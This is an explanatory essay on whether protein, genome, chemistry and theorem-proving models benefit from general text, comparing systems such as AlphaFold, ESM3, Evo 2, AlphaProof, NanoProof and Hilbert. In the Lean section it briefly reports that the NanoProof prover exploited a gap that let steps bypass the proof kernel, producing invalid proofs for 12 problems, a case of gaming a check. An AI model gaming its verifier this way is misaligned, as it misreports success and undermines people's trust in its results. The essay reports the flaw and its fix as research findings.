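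DeepMind's AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the 3D coordinates of the protein's atoms. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Scientists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, and a single structure can take months or years. AlphaFold also receives the sequences of related proteins, lined up position by position. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch once the protein folds. The network's design also reflects some geometry, such as the fact that the distances between three amino acids must form a possible triangle.

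In CASP14, a 2020 competition to predict protein structures that were not yet public, AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. To get more training data, the team used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch on these and the real structures, which considerably improved its accuracy. The network that generated this synthetic data had not been trained on prose either.

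ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is much larger. According to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), its largest version has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 2.78 billion proteins. Training took about 10²⁴ operations, which the company believed was the most computation yet used to train a biological model. ESM3 learns by filling in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function.

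EvolutionaryScale used its model ESM3 to design a green fluorescent protein, the kind of molecule that makes some jellyfish glow. The team gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids at the core of a natural fluorescent protein and tested 96 of its designs. Several glowed, including a dim one that was very different from any natural protein. A second batch of 96 designs, starting from the dim protein, included one about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, although 42% of its sequence differs from that of its closest known relative.

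Evo 2 reads DNA, up to a million letters at a time. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a version with 7 billion parameters, which trained on 2.4 trillion letters, and one with 40 billion, which trained on 9.3 trillion. To estimate how harmful a mutation is, they calculate

ln *p*(mutated sequence) − ln *p*(original sequence),

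where *p* is the probability that Evo 2 gives to a stretch of DNA. A strongly negative result means that the mutation makes the DNA look less like anything in the genomes it trained on. Without seeing any labels, Evo 2 learned where genes start, that DNA encodes proteins in groups of three letters, and even that some species use different signals to mark the end of a gene. Brixi and colleagues also trained a small classifier on top of Evo 2's internal representations, and it set a new record for identifying dangerous mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1. The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), adds a laboratory test. With other predictive models guiding it, Evo 2 designed DNA whose pattern of open and closed regions came out as intended in experiments.

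People built these datasets, even though they did not write the sequences in them. Laboratories spent decades determining the protein structures used to train AlphaFold, and biologists maintain the databases of related proteins that it needs. The Evo 2 team curated its genomes and focused early training on genes, which depends on earlier work marking where the genes are. ESM3's function labels include about 68,000 words and two-word phrases from database descriptions, so it has learned from a little prose. A developer could exclude every web page and novel and still keep all of this human-made data.

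### Starting from a language model

Text can enter a model of molecules, proteins or genomes through starting weights trained on text, joint training on text and sequences, or written descriptions attached to the sequences. *Speaking the Language of Science* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two. Its model, LOGOS, writes proteins, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials in one shared notation. One of the model's main tasks is to generate a molecule that would bind in a pocket on a given protein's surface, as many drugs do.

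Li and colleagues started with the design of Qwen3-0.6B, a small general model, and kept all, some or none of its trained weights before training on scientific data. They used Vina, a program that estimates how tightly a molecule binds, to score the molecules that the resulting models generated. Lower scores indicate tighter binding.

| Weights copied from the language model | Vina score |
|---|---|
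| None | −6.91 |
| Token embeddings only | −6.78 |
| Embeddings and main layers | −7.21 |
| All | −7.43 |

Copying only the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network, slightly worsened the score. Copying the main layers as well clearly helped, so the benefit probably doesn't come from knowing what particular words or symbols mean. Li and colleagues think language and molecules share some abstract structure, such as dependencies between distant parts of a string.

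The total gain was 0.52. Taken literally as a binding energy in kilocalories per mole, that means binding a little more than twice as tightly, which is useful but small by the standards of drug discovery. Vina's estimates are also rough. Scientific data mattered much more. When Li and colleagues removed the data on pockets and the molecules bound to them from a billion-parameter version, its score worsened from −7.64 to −3.57. Removing only the examples that translate a pocket's amino acids into chemical notation worsened the score by 1.39, more than twice the gain from the language model's weights.

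It is also unclear how much of the 0.52 to credit to ordinary text, because Qwen3 was trained on code and mathematics as well. Jiang and colleagues found that training a model first on simple exercises, such as sorting lists, helped it learn code, and the most useful weights were also in the network's inner layers. Starting LOGOS from a code model, or from a model trained on such exercises, would show whether natural language matters here at all.

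Companies seem to find it useful to start from a general language model. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, an experimental model for protein engineering, from a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o. It used the model to redesign proteins that return ordinary cells to a state resembling stem cells. The redesigned proteins worked better than the natural ones, but without an equivalent model trained from scratch for comparison, this result doesn't show how much the language training contributed.

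### Learning text and sequences together

Li and colleagues then mixed general text into the scientific data. The more text they added, the worse the designed molecules became, in models with 0.6 billion, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They conclude that a model of fixed size has limited capacity, and that maintaining its English uses some of that capacity. Luo and colleagues found a similar effect for code, where text also hurt all but the smallest models. However, Li and colleagues' task contains no English, so the score could not reflect any improvement in following requests that the models gained from the text.

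Li and colleagues use this result to argue against NatureLM, an earlier scientific model that states every task as an instruction in English. They worry that such a model will rely on general language patterns and neglect the rules particular to proteins or molecules, because there is so much more English than scientific data. Their experiment supports the concern about capacity, but it added text to the training data, which is different from using English for the instructions. The Intern-S1-Pro team drew nearly the opposite conclusion and credited joint training, along with size, for its model's lead over specialist models.

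The latest Claude models show that a general model can become very good at protein sequences. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginning of a protein and asked for the next amino acids. So that models could not rely on the literature, he chose 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from families of unknown function, each with at most three papers about it. He scored each model by how much more accurate it was on the real proteins than on shuffled copies, because a model using only amino acid frequencies would do equally well on both.

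| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein sequences only | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein sequences only | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| ProtGPT3-1.3B | Protein sequences only | 11.6 |
| GPT and Gemini models | General | under 3 |

Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid correctly 54% of the time. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained it on large numbers of protein sequences, and there is good evidence for this. The Claude models did better on larger protein families, as protein models do, and they succeeded even on families with no papers about them. The GPT and Gemini models were presumably trained on much the same literature, but they could hardly do the task. Training on prose about proteins therefore doesn't seem to produce this skill.

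Fable 5.2's lead also doesn't show that text improves a protein model, because Fable is probably far larger than ProGen3-3B and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sequences it trained on. But the lead is evidence against any strong version of the worry about capacity, since a big enough model can apparently learn a great deal of English and still outperform every open protein model Tu ran. The comparison is a little unfair to some of those models. The older ESM-2, for example, normally uses the sequence on both sides of a missing amino acid. It scored 34.6 with both sides and 7.0 with only the left.

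### Written labels, and other ways to ask

ESM3 is an example of the remaining route, which combines words with sequences. A user can prompt it with a keyword for a type of enzyme and the structure of the active site, and ESM3 generates a protein to hold that site in place. EvolutionaryScale did this for an enzyme that breaks down plastic.

There is little sign that the labels improve what the model learns about sequences. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* tested whether models place proteins near the same relatives as standard models of evolution do. ESM2, which learned from sequences alone, agreed with the evolutionary models more than ESM3 did. In one comparison, the share of groups with high overlap was 29.9% for ESM2 and 22.1% for ESM3. ESM3 also learned from structures, so the labels may not be the cause. ProstT5, which adds structure to an older sequence model, mostly did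 slightly better than the original, so extra kinds of data don't always hurt.

Natural language is a convenient way to tell a model what to design, but DNA can also serve as the prompt. In bacteria, genes that work together often sit next to each other. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* uses this pattern by prompting Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, with the DNA around a gene of known function. Evo then generates new genes that are likely to have a related function. This method needs no English in the training data, but the user has to know enough biology to choose a suitable DNA prompt.

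Developers can also add verbal descriptions after training a model. In May 2026, Biohub (2026), a research organization in California, released ESMC, a newer protein model in the ESM family. To find out what ESMC had learned, Biohub separated its internal activity into about 16,000 features, then had AI agents compare the features with protein databases and summarize each one in English. ESMC learned the features without these descriptions, but people need them to understand the features. Describing a protein's function in words is the one task here that plainly requires language, and technical papers contain most of the vocabulary for it.

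### General models against specialists

Until recently, general models were useful in this field mainly for reading papers and running other people's software. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, the models designed proteins themselves, using only reasoning and ordinary code. To design a small protein that would bind an immune receptor, the model first proposed how the protein and receptor might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids.

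OpenAI tried 14 kinds of task on a computer. The Japanese site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists the main scores.

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fit a small molecule into a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

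The 43.7% score came from an unreleased internal model, which did best on most of the tests. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same task, but scored 93% at fitting small molecules. General models are trained on a lot of text about well-known drugs and proteins, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that memorization may have raised some of the scores.

Laboratory tests are harder to pass from memory. The protein company Onava made 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The rates come from separate experiments, and success depends heavily on the target. Of GPT-6.2's 35 successes, 18 were against one target and only one was against another. In a second round, OpenAI's models redesigned three binding loops in each of six small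 antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound. That task is easier because most of each antibody stays the same.

The first round also depended on a specialist model, which supplied the amino acid sequences for the shapes GPT-6.2 designed and helped choose which candidates to make. This fits Tu's results, in which GPT-6.2 showed almost no grasp of unfamiliar sequences. It can apparently reason about geometry and chemistry without having learned the statistics of proteins, for which it relies on a tool. Products are developing along the same lines. OpenAI describes GPT-Rosalind, its reasoning model for the life sciences, as combining better tool use with a deeper understanding of chemistry, proteins and genomes.

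If specialist tools do the sequence work, a restricted system still lacks a planner to decide what to design and which tool to run. OpenAI's models appear to plan using mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, all of which are covered in textbooks and papers. Much as with mathematics, the question is whether a model could learn to plan as well from textbooks and papers alone. OpenAI's tests can't show this because all its models learned from general text.

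OpenAI's models are weak, however, at predicting a structure from its sequence, and the leading systems for this task still use no prose. The main recent change in these systems is how they use related proteins. AlphaFold 3 looks them up for each new protein, while ESMFold2, which is built on ESMC, can work from a single sequence because ESMC has already learned from many others. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 passed a structure benchmark on 50% of antibody–antigen pairs, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3.

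Results are more mixed when the task is to predict a property, such as whether a mutation is harmful. Tu mentions that GPT-6 Astra, which scored 2.9 points on his obscure proteins, ranked mutations in SOD1, a gene linked to the nerve disease ALS, as well as ESM-2 did. SOD1 has a large literature, so GPT-6 Astra's training data may have covered many of the mutations. Text adds knowledge here because the results of experiments on patients and cells are not in the sequence. For a protein that nobody has studied, there is no literature to train on, and a sequence model is the better choice. The relevant literature is technical, so a restricted model that keeps scientific papers would keep most of this advantage.

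Sequence models have weaknesses at this task, but lack of prose doesn't seem to be the cause. *Beyond the Black Box* tested several predictors on 39 mutations of one gene, scoring each by the probability that it ranks a harmful mutation above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 scored 0.708, while AlphaMissense, a specialist based on AlphaFold that doesn't learn from prose either, scored 0.935. These scores are imprecise because the set had only 11 probably harmless mutations. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* similarly reports that, for rare mutations, models like Evo 2 often do worse than methods that compare species directly.

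### Do larger sequence models keep improving?

Protein models, at least, were still improving with size in the largest tests, so developers may be able to make further progress without text. In Tu's experiment, ProtGPT3 scored 11.6 points with 1.3 billion parameters and 27.7 with 10 billion. EvolutionaryScale found that larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems, such as bringing amino acids from distant parts of the chain together at exact positions. The larger version of Evo 2 also predicts DNA better than the smaller one, though it was trained on almost four times as much data.

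Larger models do not always perform better. ProGen3 beat ProtGPT3 with less than a third of the parameters. *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* describes PoET-2, a 182-million-parameter model that its developers say outperforms models orders of magnitude larger. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) found that two models from the same family, with 120 million and 350 million parameters, did about equally well at predicting which parts of a protein form coils or sheets. Pretraining on sequences mattered far more than size for an older model, ProtBERT, which performed almost at chance when it started from random weights.

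Better sequence prediction does not reliably improve results on other tasks. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis of 46 tasks, in which performance improved predictably with scale on only 39%. The scores of Li and colleagues' designed molecules improved from −7.64 to −7.73 to −7.76 as LOGOS grew from 1 to 3 to 8 billion parameters. This eightfold increase in size gained 0.12, less than a quarter of what the smaller model had gained from the language model's weights.

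Models of small molecules have the most trouble, though they do learn some chemistry from SMILES strings. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) tested whether models represent 78 kinds of molecular substructure, such as particular rings, and most pretrained models did much better than the same models with random weights. But *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* (2026) cites a finding that, even with the best pretraining, models did worse than decision trees, a much simpler method, trained directly on the task. It also cites a finding that larger models and more data kept lowering the pretraining loss but hardly improved performance on practical tasks. Another source of information may therefore help most in chemistry. Experimental measurements are the obvious candidate, and neither finding suggests that general text would do better.

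## Does machine theorem proving depend on informal reasoning?

The evidence so far that theorem provers benefit from mathematical prose is much clearer than the evidence that they benefit from general text. Formal proof should suit a model trained on restricted data, because a computer checks every step, so the model can learn by trial and error and doesn't need to write readable English. Small provers that learn from mathematical text, code and their own successful proofs can solve olympiad problems. However, the systems with the highest scores on harder tests plan in prose before they write a formal proof, and they usually rely on a general model to do the planning.

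### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. It treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type. To prove "if P and Q, then Q and P", for example, one writes a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A small central program called the kernel checks that the object has the right type, regardless of how a person or a model found the proof.

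Most people don't write these objects by hand but use tactics, short commands that change the list of goals still to prove. Suppose the goal is to prove that *n* < 2*n* for every whole number *n* above 0. One tactic splits this into the case where *n* is 0, which contradicts the assumption that *n* is above 0, and the case where *n* is one more than another whole number. The proof is finished when no goals remain. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains more than 255,000 formal proofs.

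A system can still accept an invalid proof if some steps bypass the kernel. Kripner and Straka ran Lean one tactic at a time through a tool whose older version did not send every step to the kernel. Their prover exploited this gap and produced incorrect proofs for 12 problems. They fixed the checking and now also verify every finished proof separately.

A proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement. Lean defines many operations that mathematicians would leave undefined, so 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by 0 usually gives 0. A careless translation into Lean can therefore turn a hard problem into a trivial one. *Seed-Prover 1.5*, by Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), reports that this happened with some of its system's apparent solutions to the Erdős problems, a famous collection of research questions.

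### Two families of provers

Some provers search for a proof step by step. A fairly small network takes the current goals and proposes tactics, without ever having to write prose. Lean runs the tactics and returns the new goals, and a search algorithm selects which line to pursue. Other provers are language models that write a whole proof at once, usually after reasoning in prose, and Lean checks it at the end. Some newer systems are in between, such as Seed-Prover 1.5, which submits one lemma at a time and keeps those that pass.

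Ordinary mathematical writing helped even the early step-by-step provers. In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI built GPT-f, a language model that proved theorems in the formal language Metamath. They found that pretraining on text helped substantially, and that mathematical text helped more than general web text. This suggests that a restricted model may lose less capability if its training data includes technical prose than if it includes only formal material.

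Draft, Sketch and Prove, a method from 2022, made informal reasoning a separate step. It starts from an informal proof written by a person or a model. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex then wrote a formal sketch with gaps, which a conventional automated prover filled in. On miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems written in formal languages, the method raised the share solved from 20.9% to 39.3%. The lower figure is for the automated prover without a sketch, so the gain reflects the combined effect of the informal proof and a language model that can formalize it.

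### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the most important case here because its prover is close to a restricted model, while other parts of the system are not. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a step-by-step prover built around a 3-billion-parameter network.

| Stage | What the network learned from | Role of a general model |
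|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | None described |
| Fine-tuning | About 300,000 proof steps that people wrote for Mathlib | None |
| Main reinforcement learning | Its own proofs and disproofs, from about 80 million formal statements | Gemini translated the statements from about 1 million informal problems |
| Extra training on a hard problem | Its own proofs and disproofs of hundreds of thousands of variants | Gemini wrote many of the variants |

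Pretraining made about 50 passes over the data to teach the network programming syntax, logical structure and mathematical language before it was trained on the much smaller set of formal proofs. Hubert and colleagues call this pretraining "an essential foundation", though they report no experiment without it.

It is unclear how restricted the pretraining data was. The paper twice describes it as code and mathematical text, but its discussion of test leakage mentions "a broad web corpus" that might have included informal solutions. This could mean that the mathematical text came from many websites or that the data also included some general text. The team excluded all Lean code from pretraining.

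During reinforcement learning, the system assigned each statement at random to be proved or disproved. It favoured statements that the prover had rarely tried or had solved only some of the time. The prover lost one point for every tactic, which encouraged short proofs. When a tactic split a goal into several parts, only the longest branch counted, which rewarded even splits. The prover then trained on its successful attempts, with human proofs making up a tenth of each batch.

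Gemini supplied AlphaProof with questions, whereas the general models behind Hassid and colleagues' training data supplied worked solutions. The translations did not have to be faithful, because AlphaProof could learn from any valid formal statement by proving or disproving it. A much weaker translator might therefore have been enough. Translation still took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

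The trained prover was already strong without any extra training on the test problems:

| Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a difficult American competition for undergraduates. In the first two rows, the general model, Gemini, only translated the training problems. The last row adds problem variants, some written by Gemini and some by an ordinary program, but it also uses about a thousand times as much computation as the row above. The table therefore does not show how many of the extra solutions are due to Gemini.

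AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. With a fourth solution from a separate geometry system, DeepMind's score reached silver-medal level. Human experts translated the problems into Lean. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidates, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the third. A restricted model would need another way to generate candidates, though this seems the easiest of Gemini's functions to replace, because the candidates only have to include the right answer.

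### Who translates the problems?

AlphaProof's dependence on a model that can interpret English is clearest in autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. DeepMind started with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized and used Gemini to write explanations of the translations. The team then fine-tuned Gemini and had it attempt problems with known translations. AlphaProof checked each attempt by trying to prove that it was equivalent to the expert's version. This process eventually produced about 70,000 training examples.

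The finished translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems on its first attempt. It got 81% right in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, where problems often describe games or arrangements in everyday language. People also find these hard to formalize. The experts failed to translate one of the two combinatorics problems from the 2024 olympiad on the first day.

Autoformalization also wastes most of its output when the translations have to be faithful. For *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems by machine translation followed by several rounds of checking. Lean accepted 92.4% of the initial translations as well-formed. General models then translated each of these back into English and compared it with the original, which left 32.7% of the initial translations. After an automated search for false statements and a review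 by olympiad medallists, 21.7% remained.

The human review cost $6.89 per statement. At that price, reviewing one statement for each of AlphaProof's million informal problems would cost about $7 million, which a large laboratory could easily afford. But reviewers would still need translated statements to check, and Yu and colleagues used general models both to create the translator's training data and to reject most of its output.

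A restricted model trained on textbooks and papers might learn to translate mathematical English by itself. It could also avoid some of this translation by inventing formal problems. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes an earlier prover, STP, that generates new conjectures related to existing formal statements and trains on those it can prove. With 7 billion parameters, STP solved 67.6% of the miniF2F benchmark in 25,600 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 itself turns the intermediate steps of hard proofs into new training problems.

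### Geometry without human proofs

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024, uses a language model trained only on invented problems. A program drew random geometric diagrams, deduced everything it could about them, and worked backwards from each conclusion to find the steps needed to prove it. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, and DeepMind trained the model on them from random weights. The model suggests extra points or lines to add to a diagram, and a deduction program uses them to search for a proof. The deduction program solved 14 of 30 olympiad geometry problems alone and 25 with the language model.

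Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem at the 2024 olympiad. Its developers compared a model trained from scratch on synthetic geometry with one first pretrained on mathematical data. The pretrained model started with a lower loss, but after 200 billion tokens of geometry training both had the same loss. OpenAI had similarly found that starting Codex from a text model made training faster but did not improve the final result.

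A model therefore doesn't need human proofs for olympiad geometry, and training first on mathematical text seems to save only time. This may not be true in other parts of mathematics. Olympiad geometry uses a small set of objects and rules, so a program can generate an almost endless supply of relevant theorems. Random statements about groups or integrals, for example, are much more likely to be trivial or pointless.

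### How far does a small restricted prover get?

NanoProof is a small system modelled on AlphaProof, with openly available data and code. Kripner and Straka trained its 1-billion-parameter network from random weights on 10 billion tokens of web text about mathematics and code from the Nemotron-CC-Math corpus, then fine-tuned it on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. For reinforcement learning, they used about 97,000 statements from an existing collection of machine translations, so NanoProof relies indirectly on the model that produced the translations.

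After 45 hours of reinforcement learning, NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F problems within 16 attempts each (pass@16). Kripner and Straka left out extra training on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub because it had brought no improvement in earlier trials. They did not test leaving out the mathematical web text, which would have shown how much such a prover gains from prose.

Provers built on large language models score far higher than NanoProof. Kripner and Straka list 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 at pass@32 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover. Most of this gap could come from NanoProof's small scale, so it does not measure the value of general text. AlphaProof uses nearly the same method as NanoProof, with three times the parameters and about 800 times as many practice problems, and it reached 96.3% with two minutes of search on one chip.

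Comparing the systems by computation is unreliable. Kripner and Straka estimate that NanoProof used 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations and AlphaProof 2.4 × 10²⁵, or 63,000 times as many. About 40% of AlphaProof's total is the extra training on individual test problems, and another third is translation. NanoProof's total excludes the computation used to translate its problems. The ratio falls to 17,000 if AlphaProof's total includes only its main reinforcement learning. Kripner and Straka also assume that every chip ran at its full advertised speed, and they leave out AlphaProof's pretraining.

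When a prover starts from a general model, its developers often report the computation used for fine-tuning but omit the largest part, which somebody else used to train the base model. BFS-Prover, for example, started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose pretraining alone took about 2,000 times as much computation as the whole NanoProof project. The number of attempts is also hard to compare, because one NanoProof attempt is a search of up to 512 rounds, while one Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt is a single written proof.

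### What happens without the prose?

Some provers can write a proof with or without reasoning in prose first, which allows a more direct test. Ren and colleagues trained two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, to work both ways.

| Parameters | Test | Attempts | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | miniF2F | 32 | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| 671 billion | miniF2F | 32 | 73.8% | 82.4% |
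| 7 billion | miniF2F | 8,192 | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| 671 billion | miniF2F | 8,192 | 78.3% | 88.9% |
| 7 billion | PutnamBench | 1,024 | 23 of 658 | 11 of 658 |
| 671 billion | PutnamBench | 1,024 | 16 of 658 | 49 of 658 |

Prose makes each attempt about ten times as long, so some of the gain might come from the extra computation. But planning in words seems to use computation more efficiently than making more attempts without it. With prose, the smaller model solved 75.6% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, averaging about 144,000 tokens per problem. Without prose, it solved 73.2% in 1,024 attempts, using about 450,000 tokens per problem.

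However, on PutnamBench, a collection of formalized Putnam problems, the smaller model working without prose solved 13 problems that the larger model never solved. Ren and colleagues traced these solutions to a trick for handling the sizes of finite sets, which did not appear in the larger model's proofs. The result therefore reflects that trick more than any general effect of prose.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of prose. The prose mode received an additional round of reinforcement learning, and its first training examples contained reasoning by DeepSeek-V3, a general model. Even in the mode without prose, the larger model often wrote short English comments in its proofs. More importantly for a restricted model, both modes used the same weights, and the larger prover's weights came from DeepSeek-V3. The experiment shows that writing prose helps a model already trained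 on a great deal of it. A model never trained on prose might do better or worse than the scores in the left-hand column.

Other developers have used general models to teach provers this kind of reasoning. Kimina-Prover's training data started with finished formal proofs and their informal counterparts, and general models then wrote the thoughts that could have led from one to the other. The 72-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover solved 80.7% of miniF2F with 8,192 attempts per problem.

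### Does the planner have to be a general model?

Hilbert, a system from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, separates planning from formal proof. It first gives the problem to a specialist prover. If four attempts fail, a general model searches Mathlib for useful theorems, writes an informal proof, and turns it into a Lean sketch with gaps. The prover tries to fill each gap. The general model then attempts short proofs of the gaps the prover couldn't fill, and the system breaks any that still remain into smaller ones, up to five levels deep.

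Varambally and colleagues tried different combinations of planner and prover:

| Planner | Prover | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best of several attempts | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 92.6% | 86 of 644 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 90.8% | 88 of 660 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 99.2% | 462 of 660 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion | 98.4% | not tested |

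The planner mattered far more than the prover. Replacing Google's Gemini as the planner with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, cut the number of Putnam problems solved from 462 to 88. The prover could solve about that many by itself when it made many attempts and corrected its own errors. Replacing the prover with a much smaller one lowered the score on miniF2F by less than a percentage point.

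Both planners are general models, so training on broad data is not enough to make a good planner. Gemini is probably better at mathematics for several reasons, including its size and its training on mathematical problems. In Hilbert, it also writes proof sketches, repairs errors and proves some of the steps, as well as reasoning in prose. Varambally and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only the informal proof.

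The specialist prover is useful but perhaps not essential. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 49.1% of miniF2F when it wrote complete Lean proofs unaided, even with 16,384 attempts. But Delta Prover reached 95.9% using only general models, by dividing problems into parts and repairing proofs with Lean's error messages. A general model can apparently learn enough formal language to handle both the informal reasoning and the formal proof, at least for high-school competition problems.

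Seed-Prover 1.5 gives another estimate of how much a separate planner helps. Its Lean agent alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, while the full system solved 580. The full system adds a model that writes informal proofs, which ByteDance developed from its general model Doubao-Seed-1.6, and another model that turns those proofs into Lean sketches. On 100 problems at the level of doctoral exams or beyond, the full system solved 33, compared with 10 for the agent alone.

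*Seed-Prover 1.5* does not isolate the planner's effect either, because the full system also spent more computation on each problem, and more computation steadily raised its score. The agent alone also reasons in prose, so its score of 359 does not show how a prover would do without informal reasoning. Still, the full system seems to have used far less hardware than AlphaProof needed for its best results. Its budget per problem was 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip, compared with AlphaProof's 500 TPU-days. It solved 88% of PutnamBench, while AlphaProof solved 56% of a 189-problem subset. The chips and problems differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

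The most useful experiment on restricted models would be to put a planner trained only on technical text into a system like Hilbert. Hassid and colleagues trained models from scratch on worked solutions alone, and the models learned to reason in fluent mathematical prose, which suggests that such a planner could too. However, those models solved at most 29% of competition problems, and a weak planner may be no better than none. To match Gemini, the planner would have to be much better at mathematics, and the results from the provers don't show whether that requires general text.

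### When an outline doesn't help

*FormalMATH* seems at first to contradict the case for informal reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 425 problems, with each model making 3,200 attempts per problem. The model wrote only the formal proof in one setting, reasoned for itself first in another, and also received a solution in ordinary language in a third.

| Version | Formal proof only | Own reasoning | With a supplied solution |
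|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

The models did slightly worse with the supplied solutions than with their own reasoning, and Yu and colleagues conclude that human-written reasoning adds noise to formal proof. But the differences were about six problems for one version and two for the other, and in both cases the models still did better with the supplied solutions than with no prose at all. The models also predicted their next token with much less confidence when they had a solution to follow, with an average perplexity of 5.07 instead of 1.93, which fits the idea that they were continuing an unfamiliar kind of argument.

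In one example from the paper, the model had to prove that no integers satisfy *x*³ + *y*⁴ = 7. When it reasoned on its own, it used remainders after division by 13. Cubes leave 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, fourth powers leave 0, 1, 3 or 9, and no pair of these adds up to 7 or 20, so the claim follows. When the model was given a solution, it used remainders after division by 7, and the proof failed. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to details missing from the supplied solution.

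The outline is wrong. It argues that a cube and a fourth power can never add up to a multiple of 7, but they do whenever *x* and *y* are both multiples of 7. Adding detail would not have made Lean accept the argument. One bad outline does not explain the whole result, but it is a reason to check the supplied solutions before concluding that human reasoning is a poor guide to formal proof. In Draft, Sketch and Prove, human-written informal proofs had helped a great deal.

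## What does filtering a subject out of the training data cost in other subjects?

Most experiments so far start with technical data and test what general text adds. Since 2025, several teams have instead removed a subject from a general corpus, mainly to keep models from learning about dangerous biology, and then tested what else the models had lost. Removing a subject has almost no effect on performance in distant subjects but does some damage in closely related ones. This is mildly encouraging for restricted models. However, the teams rarely removed more than a fifth of the text, whereas a restricted model would go without most of it. They also did not remove text about people.

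### Removing text about weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list related to biological threats. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The filtered model did no better than chance on one of two tests about biological threats.

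Filtering caused no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The tests covered everyday common sense, predicting the last word of a passage, and exam questions in 53 subjects outside the targeted biology. Only a few of those subjects tested mathematics. The filtered model lacked facts about biological threats, but it could still read about biology and answer questions about those threats when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper.

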